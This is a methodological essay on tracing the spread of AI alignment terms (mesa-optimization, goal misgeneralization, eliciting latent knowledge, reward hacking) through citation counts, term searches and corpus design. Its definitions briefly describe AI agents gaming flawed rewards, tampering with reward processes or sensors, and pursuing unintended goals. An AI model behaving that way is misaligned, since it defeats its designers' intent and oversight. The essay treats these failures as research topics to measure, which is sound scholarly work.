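# Bibliometric and text-mining methods for tracing the spread of AI alignment concepts

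## The question, the concepts and the kinds of evidence

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. People in the field have named many problems, including reward hacking, mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization and eliciting latent knowledge, often in preprints, forum posts and shared documents rather than in journals. Researchers can use counts to partly answer how far any one of these names has spread and whether it changed anyone's research.

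Bibliometrics and text mining can both help trace the spread of a concept. Bibliometrics analyses the metadata of publications. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), for example, draws on citation counts, reference lists, author details and keywords. Text mining uses software to search the wording of large numbers of texts for terms and patterns. Both methods are better known for charting whole fields than for following a single name, a narrower task that requires a few terms. A *coinage* is a new name that someone gives to a problem, mechanism or research task. Its *founding document* is the paper, report or post that introduced the name, which later authors ought to cite. A *corpus* is the defined set of texts in which the analyst counts terms and citations.

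### A word, an idea and a body of research

Someone who claims that a concept "spread" may mean that more papers contain the word, that more researchers hold the idea, or that more people work on the problem. Any one of these can easily happen without the others.

Suppose that in 2021 a researcher writes a forum post about a failure she calls "rater capture", in which a language model that learns from human ratings gets better at pleasing its particular raters but stops getting better at the task. By 2024, sixty papers contain the phrase. Forty-five are by economists, who use it for credit-rating agencies that have grown too close to the firms they rate. The other fifteen use it in her sense, but only discuss the failure. Meanwhile, eighty alignment papers accurately describe her mechanism under the name "annotator pleasing", which a better-known group preferred. Nearly all of these only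 mention it in the introduction as a reason to worry, and three run an experiment. Most of the experiments come from thirty engineering teams that have measured how far a model's scores fall when new raters take over. Each team treats the drop as a nuisance in its own dataset and doesn't recognize a general problem.

A search for "rater capture" returns 60 papers. The idea appears in 95 papers (15 + 80), and 33 papers do research on the problem (3 + 30), none of which contain the phrase. The phrase alone spread in the economists' papers, the idea spread without the phrase in the "annotator pleasing" papers, and the research grew without either in the engineers' papers.

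*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that "alignment" in traditional language processing typically meant linking the corresponding elements of two sets, such as the words of a Chinese sentence and those of an English one. The word now commonly means bringing a model's outputs into line with human expectations. A count of "alignment" across twenty years of language-processing papers would therefore combine uses from two different subjects.

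Terms also change meaning within the alignment field. *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a forum post for newcomers, explains that "scheming" used to mean gaming the training process in pursuit of goals beyond the immediate context. Carlsmith's November 2023 report used the word for AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later. The usage then shifted, which the post connects with a paper by Apollo on "in-context" scheming. The post's author finds the change reasonable, but it is still a problem for yearly counts of the word, because they don't show that its meaning changed.

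A count can also rise through *relabelling*, the use of a new name for work that people were already doing, or would have done, under another name. The term then appears more often without any increase in the amount of research.

### Four coinages

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word *mesa-optimization*. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Mesa-optimization occurs when the training process, itself an optimizer, finds a model that is also an optimizer. The model's objective may differ from the one that guided the training.

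*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

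Their definition covers reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the term to any learning system and added the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. One of their examples is a language model whose prompt contained only sums with two unknown variables. When given "6 + 2", which has none, the model asked the user what 6 was before it answered. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, but a definition limited to reinforcement learning excludes it. The two papers, published in the same year, therefore use the same term with slightly different meanings.

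Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when the humans in charge cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen. The model "knows" about the tampering, and the problem is how to train it to say so. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines ELK more generally, without mentioning cameras, as the design of a training strategy that yields a capable system which honestly reports its beliefs.

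*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent exploits flaws in its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, to earn a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) traces the concept to Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct.

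Reward hacking is closely related to *specification gaming*, behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally stated but misses its purpose. Authors distinguish the two terms differently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates "reward hacking" with research on training and studies "specification gaming" in models already in use, but acknowledges that specification gaming may often result from reward hacking.

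The four concepts make a useful set because tracing them raises different problems. "Mesa-optimization" is a coined word, so a search for it should return few irrelevant results. "Reward hacking" consists of two ordinary words and has near-synonyms. "Goal misgeneralization" has two definitions from 2022. ELK first appeared as a Google document, and its abbreviation is also the name of an animal.

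### What counts, citations and neighbouring words record

A term count shows that a string of characters occurs in a text of a certain date, but not what the writer meant by it. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of alignment work in language processing, annotators reported substantial variation in how papers used "values", "safety" and "fairness". A rarer technical term may well be used more consistently than these very common words, but the analyst would need to read a sample to check.

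A citation records that one document listed another. It is good evidence of an acknowledged link but weaker evidence of where an idea came from. *MechELK* (2026), which proposes a method for drawing hidden knowledge out of language models, credits the formal introduction of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) to Mallen and colleagues. Following that citation to find the origin leads to the wrong paper, because a report by Christiano and colleagues had named the problem in December 2021. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) avoids citation networks because of similar doubts, judging citations a noisy and imperfect signal of intellectual reception. It studies co-authorship instead, which suits its question of how separate the safety and ethics communities are. Co-authorship would work less well for tracing how a new term spreads, because people often pick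 up terms from people they don't know.

The third kind of evidence is the set of words that occur in the same texts as the term. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review of the field, graphs terms that appear together in abstracts. It includes only terms with a frequency of at least ten and uses binary counting, which means that an abstract counts once for a term however often the term appears in it. The review takes words such as "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore" as signs of work on safe reinforcement learning. This interpretation seems fair, but the graph itself records only which terms appear together.

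Of the three kinds of evidence, neighbouring words probably come closest to the idea behind a term, since a word whose meaning changes tends to appear alongside different words. None of the three directly shows whether a paper researches a problem. To learn whether a paper works on reward hacking or only mentions it, someone has to read it, or train software on the judgements of people who have. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* used shared citations to find schools of thought and shared keywords to find themes, but analysed the content of the most cited works by hand because, it says, bibliometrics gives no insight into what articles contain.

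### What earlier studies measured

The early quantitative studies of AI safety examined the field's size and topics. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) used Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar to count publications in eleven areas from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted each search query until about 90 percent of a sample of its results were on topic. This limits the share of irrelevant results but does not estimate how many relevant papers the query misses. They found that activity increased markedly from 2015, and that the main source of growth was interpretability, the effort to understand how models reach their outputs.

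Reward hacking was one of the eleven areas, and a small one. Its query combined "AI" with any of four names: "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" or "reward gaming". This is a sensible way to measure the size of a topic, but it cannot trace the history of a name, because papers on wireheading and papers on reward hacking add to the same total, and the curve would look the same if one name had replaced the other. Juric and colleagues also called the mesa-optimizer an important concept for long-term research, about seven months after Hubinger and colleagues had introduced it, but ran no query for it. They acknowledged a larger gap as well, since much interesting work in the area appeared only on preprint servers or in blogs and their comment sections. They thought this made it harder to share ideas and more likely that people would reinvent them.

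Two years later, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya 2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, started from citations. It used CSET's Map of Science, which groups publications into clusters by how they cite one another. Toner and Acharya found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were AI papers and at least 5 percent contained a keyword from their list. They kept 13 after reading titles, then checked random samples of titles and abstracts and kept the eight in which at least 40 percent of papers seemed relevant to safety. These eight held 15,197 papers, compared with more than 1.9 million in all the clusters made up mostly of AI papers, so by this measure safety made up less than 1 percent of AI research.

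The method is valuable because it catches papers that share citations with safety work but use different vocabulary. However, it uses the keywords only to locate the clusters, not in the later analysis. The keyword list included "corrigibility", "wireheading" and "specification gaming", but none of the four coinages defined above. Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift" because researchers in many areas of machine learning use it.

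Toner and Acharya's clusters on reward learning, in which a system infers what humans want from their behaviour or feedback, are a real counterpart to the thirty engineering teams. The two researchers included the topic because it bears on the difficulty of specifying a goal correctly, but much of the work they found seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. The relevance judgements were also shaky. For one of these clusters, the estimated share of relevant papers is 81 percent in the body of the brief and 56 percent in its appendix. A major update of the map in August 2021 replaced the clusters before the brief came out, so nobody could simply measure the same eight again a few years later.

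Later studies have mostly taken a broader view. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) used several kinds of source, including 707 preprints, and identified subfields, their prominent researchers and their different ways of communicating. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022. Its themes include algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which lie outside Toner and Acharya's three categories, so some of the difference between 15,000 and 30,000 is presumably due to how each group defined safety.

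Searches up to October 2026 found no study that traces an alignment term from the document that coined it to an estimate of its effect on research. Two works come close. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how ideas spread through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, but the ideas are effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) scores individual terms partly by how their use spreads through citations, but it covers AI research in general, with terms like "fairness" and "deep learning".

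### The order of work

With no finished example to copy, the analyst has to assemble the procedure from parts, in a particular order. The list of names comes first, because a name missing from it will be missing from every later result. The analyst then builds the corpus and decides whether to include *informal publications*, which are forum posts, blog posts, shared documents and laboratory web reports that never reached a journal, proceedings or a preprint server. A corpus without them would leave out the founding document of ELK and date the concept too late. Next, the analyst counts the terms, follows the citations to see which uses lead back to the founding document, and maps the neighbouring words to judge whether people still mean the same thing by the name. The last step is to estimate the *counterfactual*, which is the research people would have done if nobody had named the concept,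 or if someone had named it later. This estimate needs all the earlier results and some further assumptions.

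## Listing the names one idea has gone by

A search finds only texts that contain the words on its list. Researchers rename ideas and use the same name for different ideas, so the choice of search terms can determine much of the result.

When an idea has several names, searching for only one of them undercounts the papers about it. The search can also overcount if that name is used for other ideas, as with the economists who used "rater capture" for credit-rating agencies. Over several years, undercounting can make a steady line of research look like a sudden boom.

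### When a new name looks like a new idea

Suppose researchers have written for years about a failure they call "target slippage". At the start of 2021 a popular preprint introduces the term "aim decay" for the same failure, and authors gradually switch to it. The table gives the number of papers per year in this invented case.

| Year | "target slippage" | "aim decay" | Both names | The idea under either name |
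|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2021 | 48 | 8 | 4 | 52 |
| 2022 | 40 | 24 | 9 | 55 |
| 2023 | 27 | 42 | 12 | 57 |
| 2024 | 18 | 60 | 18 | 60 |

An analyst who searches only for "aim decay" sees a topic that grew from nothing to 60 papers a year. One who searches only for "target slippage" sees a topic that lost almost two thirds of its papers. In fact the research grew by a fifth, from 50 papers to 60. Adding the two name columns doesn't work either, because it gives 78 papers for 2024 and counts 18 of them twice. Each paper should count once, however many of the names it contains. (Whether growth of a fifth is a lot depends on how fast the whole literature grew, which is a matter for the counting stage.)

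Something similar happened in language processing. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a way of choosing among several outputs from the same model. The system generates *n* candidates, measures how similar each one is to the whole set on average, and returns the candidate with the highest score:

score(y′) = (1/n) × Σ G(yᵢ, y′)

Here G is any measure of similarity between two outputs. A newer method, self-consistency, has a model solve a problem several times and returns the most frequent final answer. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is the same calculation as MBR if G equals 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. If the model answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, then 12 scores 3/5 and the others 1/5 each, so both methods return 12. Bertsch and colleagues found that several other techniques, including one called "range voting", also reduce to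 MBR or come close to it.

Meanwhile, the share of papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing research, that mention MBR by name has fallen from its peak. That peak was around 2009 according to the paper's text but in the mid-2010s according to its graph caption, so it is unclear when the decline began. Either way, someone who counted only the old name would conclude that people were giving up the method while it was popular under other names.

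Less is known about why fields do this. Bertsch and colleagues collect some suggestions from research on scientific vocabulary. Van Dyke argued in 1992 that new words appear more often in fields that prize novelty, and that computer scientists mostly reuse common words, often as metaphors. Raad suggested in 1989 that evocative names become more likely as a field becomes more public-facing and while many other new terms are appearing. "Reward hacking" fits these descriptions well. But most of this research concerns names for new things, and Bertsch and colleagues found relatively little on why people rename existing ones. Their own evidence shows that the methods are mathematically alike, but not whether the later authors knew the old name and disliked it or had never come across it.

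### From a definition to a list of names

The first step is to write down the idea without using its name. Bertsch and colleagues could recognize MBR under other names because they compared formulas. Most alignment concepts have no agreed formula, so they must be described in a careful sentence instead. For goal misgeneralization, that sentence might be "A system that received correct feedback in training keeps its skills in a new situation, but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend."

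It helps to test the sentence on a few cases before searching. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used the wrong order, the agent kept following it, moving skilfully around obstacles while its reward fell further below zero. The sentence covers this case. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. It had failed to generalize but was no longer acting competently, so the sentence excludes this case, as Shah and colleagues do.

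Next, the analyst collects names. Surveys often have a paragraph on terminology, and the related-work section of a founding document may list the names its authors knew. Later names turn up in *citation contexts*, the passages in which papers cite another work. Searching these passages for "also known as", "also called" and "we refer to this as" quickly finds candidates. Each new name leads to more papers, which may contain further names. The analyst can reasonably stop when another twenty or thirty papers add nothing.

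The list also needs variants of each name. "Misgeneralization" has a British spelling with an "s", a hyphenated form, and verbs such as "misgeneralize". A search for "misgenerali" followed by any letters catches most of them. It also catches "capability misgeneralization", Shah and colleagues' label for the opposite case, so the search should require "goal" or "objective" nearby. An abbreviation is safest when the paper also contains all or part of the full name. For example, "ELK" should count only in papers that also contain "latent knowledge", which excludes papers about the animal.

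### Goal misgeneralization

The research that made the name "goal misgeneralization" known first used a different name. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey called the failure an "objective robustness failure" in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for a 2021 conference. The abstract of the later paper by Langosco and colleagues closely follows the earlier one, with "goal misgeneralization" in place of "objective robustness failures" and "wrong goal" in place of "wrong objective". Both abstracts claim the first empirical demonstrations of the failure.

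The change of title can mislead anyone dating the term. The preprint went online in May 2021, and its early versions had the old title. A preprint server typically keeps one record for all versions of a paper, with the latest title and abstract beside the date of the first submission. A program that downloads these records will find "goal misgeneralization" in a paper dated May 2021, when its authors were still using another name for the failure. An analyst can avoid this error by downloading every version and dating the name from the first one that contains it.

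"Objective robustness" was one of several earlier candidates. In their related work, Langosco and colleagues also cite "reward-result gap" and the vocabulary of Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper on mesa-optimization. They considered "inner misalignment" too, and in this case the reason for not choosing it is on record. Many people associated the phrase with mesa-optimization, and the team did not want readers to think it had demonstrated mesa-optimization.

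Not all of these candidates should go on the list. "Objective robustness failure" belongs there because it fits the definition and is a plain synonym. A reader needs to check "inner misalignment", because some people use it for any system whose skills carry over to a new situation while its goal does not, and others use it only for systems that contain a mesa-optimizer. "Mesa-optimization" should stay off because it refers to a search process inside the model, whereas the definition above concerns behaviour. An agent may run past a coin without searching through plans. Shah and colleagues made the same distinction when they dropped the structural assumptions of the 2019 paper.

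The hardest case is "distribution shift", a much older term for a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives later. Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a strict subset of generalization failures, so the literature on distribution shift probably contains some early descriptions of the idea among many unrelated papers. Suppose that adding the term to the search returns 2,000 more papers, 40 of them relevant. Including them all would add 1,960 irrelevant papers, but excluding them would lose the 40 relevant ones, most of which may be early. A workable compromise is to include papers that mention "distribution shift" only if they also contain a phrase like "wrong goal", "unintended objective" or "proxy goal", and then read the results.

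The name seems to have been fairly stable since 2022, though papers explain it in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) begins with a policy (an agent's learned way of acting) that earns a high reward in training and a low one in testing. That description alone would again include the upside-down agent, but the paper excludes it by adding that the policy continues to act capably. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains the failure through a "proxy goal" that encourages much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but different behaviour afterwards. "Proxy" is also a central word in writing about reward hacking, so the two topics are easy to mix up.

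### Reward hacking and its relatives

Reward hacking has a less orderly history, because several of its names were current at the same time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, included "reward gaming" among its safety problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) described two sources of reward hacking: reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. According to a footnote in that paper, Everitt and colleagues had called reward hacking "reward corruption" in 2017.

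The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward function, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy that the agent actually optimizes. Writing J₁ and J₂ for the total reward that a policy can expect under each, they call the pair hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

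J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A different policy is better under each of the two rewards. In their example, a homeowner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards a robot only for the attic. The robot's reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, while to the owner the attic is worth 1 and the other two rooms together are worth 2.

This definition doesn't depend on any of the names, so it helps sort them. Skalse and colleagues count reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They find the 2018 distinction between tampering and gaming somewhat imprecise, because in principle a reward function could penalize every kind of tampering if the tampering's effects showed up in the information the function uses. An agent that tampered would then also be exploiting a gap in the reward function.

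Skalse and colleagues changed terms between versions of their paper. The version on the website of the International Conference on Machine Learning uses "reward gaming" and "ungameable" proxies, while the September 2022 preprint uses "reward hacking" and "unhackable". The proceedings of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, list the paper with "Reward Gaming" in the title and "reward hacking" in the abstract, but the PDF there has "Reward Hacking" in both. The keywords on the NeurIPS poster page include both names. A search of titles in the proceedings for "reward hacking" would therefore miss the paper that first defined it formally, and a program that removes duplicates by comparing titles would count the paper twice. Matching on authors and abstracts as well should catch most such pairs.

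Recent authors disagree about which of these names are synonyms. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as "also known as specification gaming". It applies the term both to agents that exploit a flawed reward and to agents that exploit bugs in their learning environment, and it calls the boundary between the two fuzzy. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* treats specification gaming and reward hacking as related concepts with separate sources. The broadest grouping is in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), which lists reward gaming, reward overoptimization, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as "synonymous or closely related" concepts.

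Grouping most of the terms on that list is reasonable if the aim is to measure a broad topic, but goal misgeneralization is the exception. Shah and colleagues contrasted it with specification gaming, since it can occur when the specification is correct. The formal definition also separates the two, because if the feedback is correct, the reward used in training and the true reward are the same function, and one function cannot rank π both below and above π′. An analyst who merged them could mistake a surge of papers about flawed rewards for the spread of goal misgeneralization. Wang and colleagues' view still has some merit, because in both failures a substitute for the intended goal works well for a while and then diverges from it, and an observer who sees only the resulting behaviour may struggle to tell which has happened.

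A list that records how each name relates to the idea is more useful than a plain list of synonyms. For reward hacking, it might look like this:

| Name | Relation to reward hacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gaming | The same idea in Skalse and colleagues, one part of it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | Include |
| Reward corruption | Another name for the same or a closely related idea | Include |
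| Reward tampering | A special case | Include, with its own subtotal |
| Specification gaming | A synonym for some authors, a neighbouring idea for others | Include, with its own subtotal |
| Goodhart's law | A general principle about measures that become targets | Include only alongside another name from the list |
| Goal misgeneralization | A similar failure with a different cause | Leave out |

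The subtotals let a reader who disagrees with a decision undo it. Goodhart's law needs its restriction because the principle applies far beyond AI. Skalse and colleagues' examples include universities that turned away their most qualified applicants to look more selective. Unlike this list, the four-name query that Juric and colleagues used omits "reward corruption" and "specification gaming". It does include "wireheading", which the analyst should now check against the definition.

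The list also needs updating, because new names keep appearing. The title of *Semantic Reward Collapse* is a new term for training that merges different reasons for disapproval into one signal, which leaves the system without information about why a response scored badly. The paper distinguishes this from specification gaming. Wang and colleagues propose a "Proxy Compression Hypothesis", which attributes reward hacking partly to the information lost when complicated human aims are reduced to a simple score. Both terms concern the loss of information when many judgements become one number. Neither is currently a synonym for reward hacking, but the analyst should watch for later authors who use one of them that way.

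### Judging a sample of the results

Two people should now test the list by separately reading the same random sample of results. For each paper, they decide whether it contains the idea matching the written definition, under any name. Suppose a search for reward hacking under all its names returns 400 papers, and judges A and B each read the same 100. They both accept 70 and reject 16. A alone accepts another 8, and B alone accepts another 6.

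The judges agree on 86 papers out of 100, which sounds better than it is. Two people who accept most of what they read will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two coders, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A accepts 78 percent of the papers and B accepts 76 percent, so pₑ = (0.78 × 0.76) + (0.22 × 0.24) ≈ 0.65, and κ ≈ 0.60. This result is middling, since a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 14 disputed papers are worth examining. If most of them concern reward tampering, the definition is probably vague on that point, and the judges should rewrite it and test it on a fresh sample.

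Two more figures describe the search itself:

precision = relevant papers returned / all papers returned

recall = relevant papers returned / all relevant papers in the corpus

Suppose the judges discuss their disagreements and agree that 75 papers in the sample are relevant. Precision is then 75 percent, give or take about 8 points for a sample this size, so about 300 of the 400 results are relevant. Adding a loose term like "distribution shift" usually raises recall and lowers precision, so reporting only one of these figures can make a poor list look good.

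Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on papers the search did not find. One approach is to have judges read a random sample of those papers. If the corpus contains 20,000 of them and the judges find one relevant paper in a sample of 500, the best estimate is that the search missed 40. If the search found 300 relevant papers, recall would then be 300/340, or 88 percent. But with only one relevant paper in the sample, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 220, putting recall between 58 percent and nearly 100 percent.

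The other approach is to compile a list of relevant papers without using the search, perhaps from the reference lists of several surveys, and see how many the search returns. If it finds 40 out of 50, recall is 80 percent. This takes much less reading, but surveys favour well-known papers, which are more likely to use the standard names, so the figure tends to be too high. Doing both is better, and a large gap between the two estimates suggests that some name is still missing.

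A study of change over time needs separate estimates of recall for the years before and after a new name for the idea appeared, because one overall figure is not enough to rule out a false rise. If 100 papers discuss an idea every year, and the search finds half of them before 2021 but nine tenths afterwards because its list lacks some older names, the count rises from 50 to 90 even though the number of papers hasn't changed.

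## Assembling the papers and counting a term

Once the list of names is ready, the analyst chooses a corpus to search. This choice affects both how many papers can contain a term and the total they are compared with, so the same term can rise in one corpus and fall in another.

### Sources of papers

Six sources hold most of the formal literature on AI. ArXiv is the preprint server that most AI researchers use, and anyone can download its papers and their metadata. unarXive provides arXiv papers as plain text instead of typesetting code and links citations to entries in the reference list. Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research in all fields, collect records from many publishers and servers. S2ORC adds machine-readable full text for open-access papers in Semantic Scholar. Conferences also publish their accepted papers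 in proceedings.

| Source | Coverage | Full text | Duplicates | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, including many that no conference accepted | Yes | One record per preprint, but many papers are also in proceedings | First submission and later versions |
| unarXive | arXiv papers up to the cut-off of each edition | Yes, with citations marked | As for arXiv | As for arXiv |
| S2ORC | Papers from many publishers and servers | Open-access papers only | Merges many versions of the same paper | Usually one date per merged record |
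| Semantic Scholar | As for S2ORC, but wider | Mostly abstracts | Merges many versions | Usually one date per merged record |
| OpenAlex | Journals, proceedings and preprints in all fields | Mostly abstracts | Merges many versions, but misses some | One main date per merged record |
| Conference proceedings | Accepted papers only | Usually | Few within one conference | Often months after the preprint |

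Most studies combine several of these sources. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, took their lists of papers from the ACL Anthology, which includes abstracts, and from DBLP, a computer-science bibliography that doesn't. They looked for the missing abstracts in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview, a site that many conferences use for peer review, and ended up with abstracts for 48,604 of 49,725 papers (97.7 percent). Of the 1,121 papers still without abstracts, 801 were from NeurIPS, so counts of a term popular at that conference would miss more papers than the overall figure suggests.

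For *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI research treats racial harm, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected papers from the conference proceedings and used OpenAlex only where a program could not read the conference's pages. They dropped just 54 of 69,344 papers for lack of a usable abstract.

A corpus that combines preprints and conference papers will contain many papers twice. Suppose a search finds a term in 120 preprints and 70 conference papers, and 55 of the conference papers are also among the preprints. There are 120 + 70 − 55 = 135 distinct papers. If a program that matches papers by title finds only 45 of the 55 pairs, because authors changed the other ten titles before publication, it will report 145.

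The two versions of a paper also have different dates. A preprint from October 2024 may not appear in proceedings until July 2025, so a count by conference date puts it a year later. As with goal misgeneralization, the best date for tracing a name is that of the first version that contains it. The same rule has to apply to every year, because switching from conference dates to preprint dates halfway through would move some papers to earlier years and create a bump in the curve unrelated to use of the term.

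### Abstracts and full text

A search of titles and abstracts usually finds fewer papers than a search of full text. An abstract has perhaps 200 words, and most of them describe the paper's own contribution. A paper that mentions goal misgeneralization once, as a reason to test agents in unfamiliar settings, will probably leave it out of the abstract. Silva and Oduro, who searched only titles and abstracts, acknowledge this and describe their figures as measures of what each field chooses to put forward.

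The ratio of full-text counts to abstract counts can change as a term ages, so a fixed multiplier won't reliably convert one to the other. Suppose a term appears in 10 abstracts and 30 full texts in 2022, and in 15 abstracts and 150 full texts in 2025. Its abstract count grew by half, while its full-text count grew fivefold. Both figures may be right if work centred on the problem grew slowly while passing mentions of it became common.

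Counting a term in full text introduces two errors of its own, one of which comes from reference lists. *Goal Misgeneralization* is the title of a paper by Shah and colleagues, so every paper that cites it contains the phrase, even if the phrase appears nowhere else. The program should remove the references before counting, or it will partly be counting citations.

The other error arises when full text is easier to get for some years than for others. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 papers a year, and every year 6 percent of them use a term somewhere and 1 percent use it in the abstract. The analyst has full text for 400 papers from 2020 and 900 from 2025, and searches only the abstracts of the rest.

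2020: (400 × 0.06) + (600 × 0.01) = 30 papers

2025: (900 × 0.06) + (100 × 0.01) = 55 papers

The count nearly doubles even though nobody's use of the term has changed. Keeping two separate series is safer, one for abstracts across the whole corpus and one for full text in a source that has it for every year.

### Growing a corpus from a reading list

One way to build a corpus of alignment research is to start with papers that people in the field have already listed. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues did this for *Understanding AI alignment research*, starting with a bibliography from 2020 and adding papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own searches, for a total of 707 arXiv papers. They also collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for the field.

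The number of preprints per year fell sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising. The preprint count fell because many of the source lists had not been updated since 2020. An analyst using this first version of the collection to trace "mesa-optimization", a term coined in 2019, would have found that the literature appeared to shrink just as the term began to circulate.

Kirchner and colleagues repaired the gap with a classifier, in four steps.

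1. They used a language model called SPECTER to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, such that related papers get similar lists.
2. They trained a logistic regression, which weights those numbers to produce a score between 0 and 1, to tell the alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that the alignment papers cited.
3. They tested it on the fifth of the papers that they had kept out of training. Its AUC was 0.75, which means that a randomly chosen alignment paper scored higher than a randomly chosen cited paper 75 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent.
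4. They scored every paper in arXiv's artificial-intelligence section and added those above 75 percent, a cut-off unrelated to the AUC. This brought in 4,621 papers.

After the repair, preprints rose about as fast as forum posts. The original fall was probably false, but the size of the new rise is less certain. The added papers outnumber the originals by more than six to one, and the study gives no estimate of how many were about alignment. It did check that the classifier rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics, but these are much easier to reject than ordinary AI papers. Even a small error rate can make the count grow. If the classifier wrongly accepts 3 percent of unrelated papers, it adds 150 in a year when the section has 5,000 of them and 600 in a year when it has 20,000.

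Kirchner and colleagues also divided the original preprints and posts into groups by k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres among the texts, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They chose five groups, acknowledging that the number was partly subjective, and named them after looking at the leading authors and most common words: agent alignment (567 texts), alignment foundations (988), tool alignment (593), AI governance (383) and value alignment (670). These sizes add up to 3,201, but there were only 2,845 preprints and posts, and Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

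The clusters are still useful for deciding what a corpus should include. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. A corpus that leaves out informal publications therefore over-represents applied research, and terms coined in theoretical work will look rarer than they are.

### Filtering whole conferences

The alternative is to start with everything a set of conferences published and then pick out the relevant papers. This avoids depending on anyone's reading list and gives the analyst a clear total to divide by.

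Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They left out preprints, partly because these lack peer review and partly because many would reappear in the proceedings. They then searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which reduced the corpus to about 11,800 papers. Finally, they used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each paper's main topic was AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442.

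The second filter was necessary because the keywords also matched many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 labelled papers, Roytburg and Miller found that the keywords caught 91 percent of safety papers and 80 percent of ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41 percent for the safety keywords and 56 percent for the ethics ones. These rates are not very surprising given that the lists include words like "testing", "validation" and "transparency". The 91 percent figure is probably too high, because the known safety papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords.

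Two people checked 120 of the language model's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, and one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of .925 between the two people, but 111/120 is exactly 0.925, so this looks like simple agreement with no correction for chance. The true kappa would almost certainly be lower.

The printed safety keywords include "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" but not "goal misgeneralization" or "mesa-optimization". Papers on the last two can enter the corpus only if they contain another keyword, such as "out-of-distribution". The 6,442 papers suit the study's question about who works with whom, but using them to compare the spread of those four names would bias the result. An analyst making that comparison would do better to go back to the 102,329 papers.

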